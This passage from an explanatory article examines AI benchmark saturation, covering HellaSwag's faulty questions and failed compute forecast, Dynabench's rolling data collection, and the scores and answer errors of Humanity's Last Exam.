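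Excluding those four results, the next five scores range from 96.4% to 95.6%. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives them an index of 0.92, which is very high saturation. With the full sample of 10,000 questions, the index is about 0.0002, because the 0.8-point gap is nearly three standard errors.

Faulty questions make such small gaps hard to interpret. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, the revised version of their HellaSwag audit, Chizhov and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the marked answer wrong for 1.1% of the questions and labeled 8.0% as having several correct options. If that 8.0% really do have two equally good options, a perfect reader would choose the marked one only half the time on those questions and score about 96% at best. A model could then reach 99% only if something besides plausibility helped it pick the marked option, such as writing style or memory of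 the source article.

The 8.0% estimate is unreliable, so this calculation doesn't prove that Cloudflare's models used such clues. But it shows why a higher score isn't clearly better near the top, where the last few points may come from matching the answer key on questions that have no single right answer.

### Who still reports the scores

Chizhov and colleagues list GPT-4, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 among the models whose developers reported HellaSwag scores. The first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models with downloadable weights, also included HellaSwag. These evaluations generally use the public validation set, because HellaSwag's makers kept the test answers hidden. Recent scores therefore generally come from different questions than the test results in the original paper.

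HellaSwag is now mainly useful for testing small models and base models. A base model has finished its general training on text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. HellaSwag suits base models because a tester can compare the probabilities of the four endings without asking the model a question. Small models still have room to improve on the test (Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, scores 62%), so a developer can use them to compare two sets of training data with little compute.

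Large base models still appear in HellaSwag comparisons too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from a Chinese AI company, cites the dataset, and DeepSeek lists zero-shot results for three of its base models alongside other tests:

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 86.4% | 85.7% | 88.0% | 2.3 |
| WinoGrande | 78.9% | 79.5% | 81.5% | 2.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8% | 69.5% | 76.8% | 14.0 |
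| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 11.3 |

V4-Pro leads V4-Flash and the older V3.2 on HellaSwag by too much to be chance, so the test still distinguishes it from them. But the differences on the programming and long-document tests are several times larger. V4-Flash scores slightly below V3.2 on HellaSwag, which could be chance, but is clearly ahead of it on the other two tests. HellaSwag therefore adds little information for a developer choosing among models of this size.

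V4-Pro's base model scored 88.0% zero-shot, while GPT-4 scored 95.3% with 10 examples in the prompt, so the lower score does not show that V4-Pro has less common sense than GPT-4.

SWAG is now used mostly for teaching. Hugging Face's introductory guide to multiple-choice tasks, for example, shows how to fine-tune BERT on it. ANLI is still used to evaluate language models, including small ones. Microsoft reported ANLI scores for its Phi-3 models in 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists ANLI in its benchmark catalog.

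### A forecast of a billion GPU-hours

The HellaSwag team expected much slower progress. Their paper plotted models' accuracy against the computing time spent on pretraining, the general training that comes before fine-tuning. They converted this time to hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card of the day, and fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extending the line to human accuracy gave 10⁹ hours, or more than 100,000 years on one card.

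The forecast applied only if neither algorithms nor hardware improved. Its basis was also weak, because the models in the paper's results scored between about 31% and 47%, and the line had to extend almost 50 points beyond the best of them. Those models also differed in design and training text, but the line related their accuracy only to computing time.

RoBERTa soon scored 85% with far less computing time than the line implied. BERT-Large had trained for four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, or about 6,000 chip-hours. If each chip-hour equals one or two hours on the graphics card, the line rises by roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in computing time, and a score of 85% should take close to 10⁸ hours. Facebook's published training details imply that RoBERTa took about 120,000 hours on a somewhat faster card, which is hundreds of times less.

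RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT, so the improvement came from better training on more text. The HellaSwag paper had allowed for improvements in algorithms but expected that a different kind of advance would be needed. It argued that people answer HellaSwag questions by imagining the situation, and that a model trained only on text might need an exponential number of examples because people rarely write down obvious facts. For example, it is hard for a model to learn from text that drivers shouldn't stop at a red light for "at most two seconds" if people never write this down.

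The forecast for human-level accuracy turned out better than RoBERTa's result would suggest. An RTX 2080 Ti can perform about 13 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second. In 10⁹ hours it could therefore perform at most:

10⁹ × 3,600 × 1.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Both figures are rough, and the HellaSwag team's conversion depended more on a graphics card's memory speed than on its arithmetic speed. Still, the first model to reach human accuracy on HellaSwag seems to have needed about as much computation as the forecast implied.

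This agreement is probably luck, because the same line fits RoBERTa so badly. GPT-4's developers were also building a general-purpose model, so the computation used to train it doesn't show the minimum needed for HellaSwag. Gemini's jump to 96.0% after a hundred extra training steps suggests that a model can gain the final points with little extra training if it has seen the right text.

The clearest mistake was the impression that models could not practically reach human accuracy. Computation that would take a hundred thousand years on one GPU takes less than five years on 25,000 of them, and newer chips are many times faster. Developers were willing to use that much computing power because they wanted models that could do many other things.

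The team also considered that future models might succeed "only by picking up on spurious patterns". Later models could rule out many distractors by their bad writing alone, so a forecast based on how much models must learn about everyday life would overestimate the computation needed.

### Rebuilding a benchmark as models improve

The HellaSwag paper proposed that once models solved its dataset, researchers would make a new one in the same format, using the best available generator and filter, and repeat this whenever models caught up. The task itself, as opposed to one dataset, would be considered solved only when this cycle became impossible.

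The plan depends on a generator whose mistakes people notice and classifiers miss. Such a generator was easy to find in 2019, when language models often contradicted themselves. The team mentioned that the best showcase examples from GPT-2, then new, had taken up to 25 attempts. Modern models can write a sensible ending nearly every time, and human checkers would reject most of those endings because they could be right answers. Asking a model to write wrong endings on purpose would avoid that problem, but it could leave new stylistic clues.

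The cycle can therefore become impossible to continue before it has shown what the team wanted it to show. A model that writes plausible endings may still choose badly when the right ending depends on a detail of the situation. People could still write suitable questions after the procedure had stopped producing them.

Facebook's AI researchers opened the Dynabench website in 2020 and described it in a paper the following year. From the start, visitors could write examples meant to fool a model, as ANLI's writers had, but with no fixed number of rounds. The site began with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection.

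Dynabench continued as a place to run separate data-collection projects. MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, took it over from Facebook. Later projects on the platform included Adversarial Nibbler, a contest to find harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Dynabench did not become a standard ranking of language models. Akhtar and colleagues' 60 benchmarks include ANLI, a fixed dataset made by much the same method, but not Dynabench.

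Constant updates were supposed to keep Dynabench useful, but they also made it inconvenient for ranking models. Scores from different rounds can't be compared directly because the questions and the target model have changed, so developers would have to retest all the older models each time. Someone also has to keep paying or persuading people to write and check new examples, which becomes more expensive as models make fewer mistakes. A developer who wants one number for a release announcement can get it from a fixed dataset in minutes.

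Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless recommend regular updates and adversarial data collection, arguing that developers can't keep optimizing for questions that change. Their own results offer limited support for this. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, both add new questions over time but have indexes of 0.99 and 0.77. New questions can prevent memorization, but they don't separate the top models if those models are about equally good at that type of question or the test has too few questions.

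*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) attributes the constant demand for new benchmarks both to better models and to test questions that end up in training data. Updating a benchmark addresses the problem of questions in training data, but keeping up with better models requires harder questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a set of 2,500 questions on academic subjects, written by experts and filtered against models. Like ANLI's writers, contributors tested their questions on models, in this case several leading ones. A question could go forward only if the models failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Phan and colleagues, who introduced the exam, logged about 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 of these, which then went to expert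 reviewers.

Unlike SWAG, HellaSwag and ANLI, the exam doesn't require that ordinary people find the answers easy. Crowd workers could check whether a woman is likely to bathe a dog in a bucket, but they can't check a question about organic chemistry or ancient inscriptions. As models caught up with ordinary readers, the makers of difficult tests had to turn to specialists, who are scarcer and cost more.

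The best model in the original paper scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2. The two results are not directly comparable because Fable 5.2 could use tools, such as web search. Tools probably explain only a small part of the increase. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

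A model with web access may look up the exam's answers. For the Mythos Preview test, Anthropic blocked known web pages that discuss the exam. It then used another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to review the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong after confirming that Mythos Preview had found it on such a page. This catches answers that a model looks up during the test but not ones it learned in training.

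The screening lowered the first scores, as happened with ANLI's target models. This can't explain most of the rise from 8% to 74.2%, but it makes the 8% a poor measure of models' knowledge in early 2025.

The exam still separated strong models in late 2026. The three other scores in Anthropic's comparison were 67.7%, 65.6% and 57.2%, and a lead of 6.5 points on 2,500 questions is about five standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues had earlier calculated an index of 0.22 for the exam, from top scores that spanned 11.4 points, and classed this as low saturation. But they also count top models as statistically alike if the gap is below 1.96 standard errors, and with the reduced sample the 11.4-point gap was only 1.23 standard errors. By that rule, the exam would not separate the top models, although they use it as an example of a test that does. With the full sample, the gap was almost nine standard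 errors.

The room left for improvement depends on how many of the exam's answers are correct. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts would disagree with about 15% of them. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicts 29% of the answers. Screening questions against models raises the share of wrong answers, as it did for ANLI before verification. If 15% of the exam's answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly would score about 85%, only 11 points above the best score in Anthropic's comparison.
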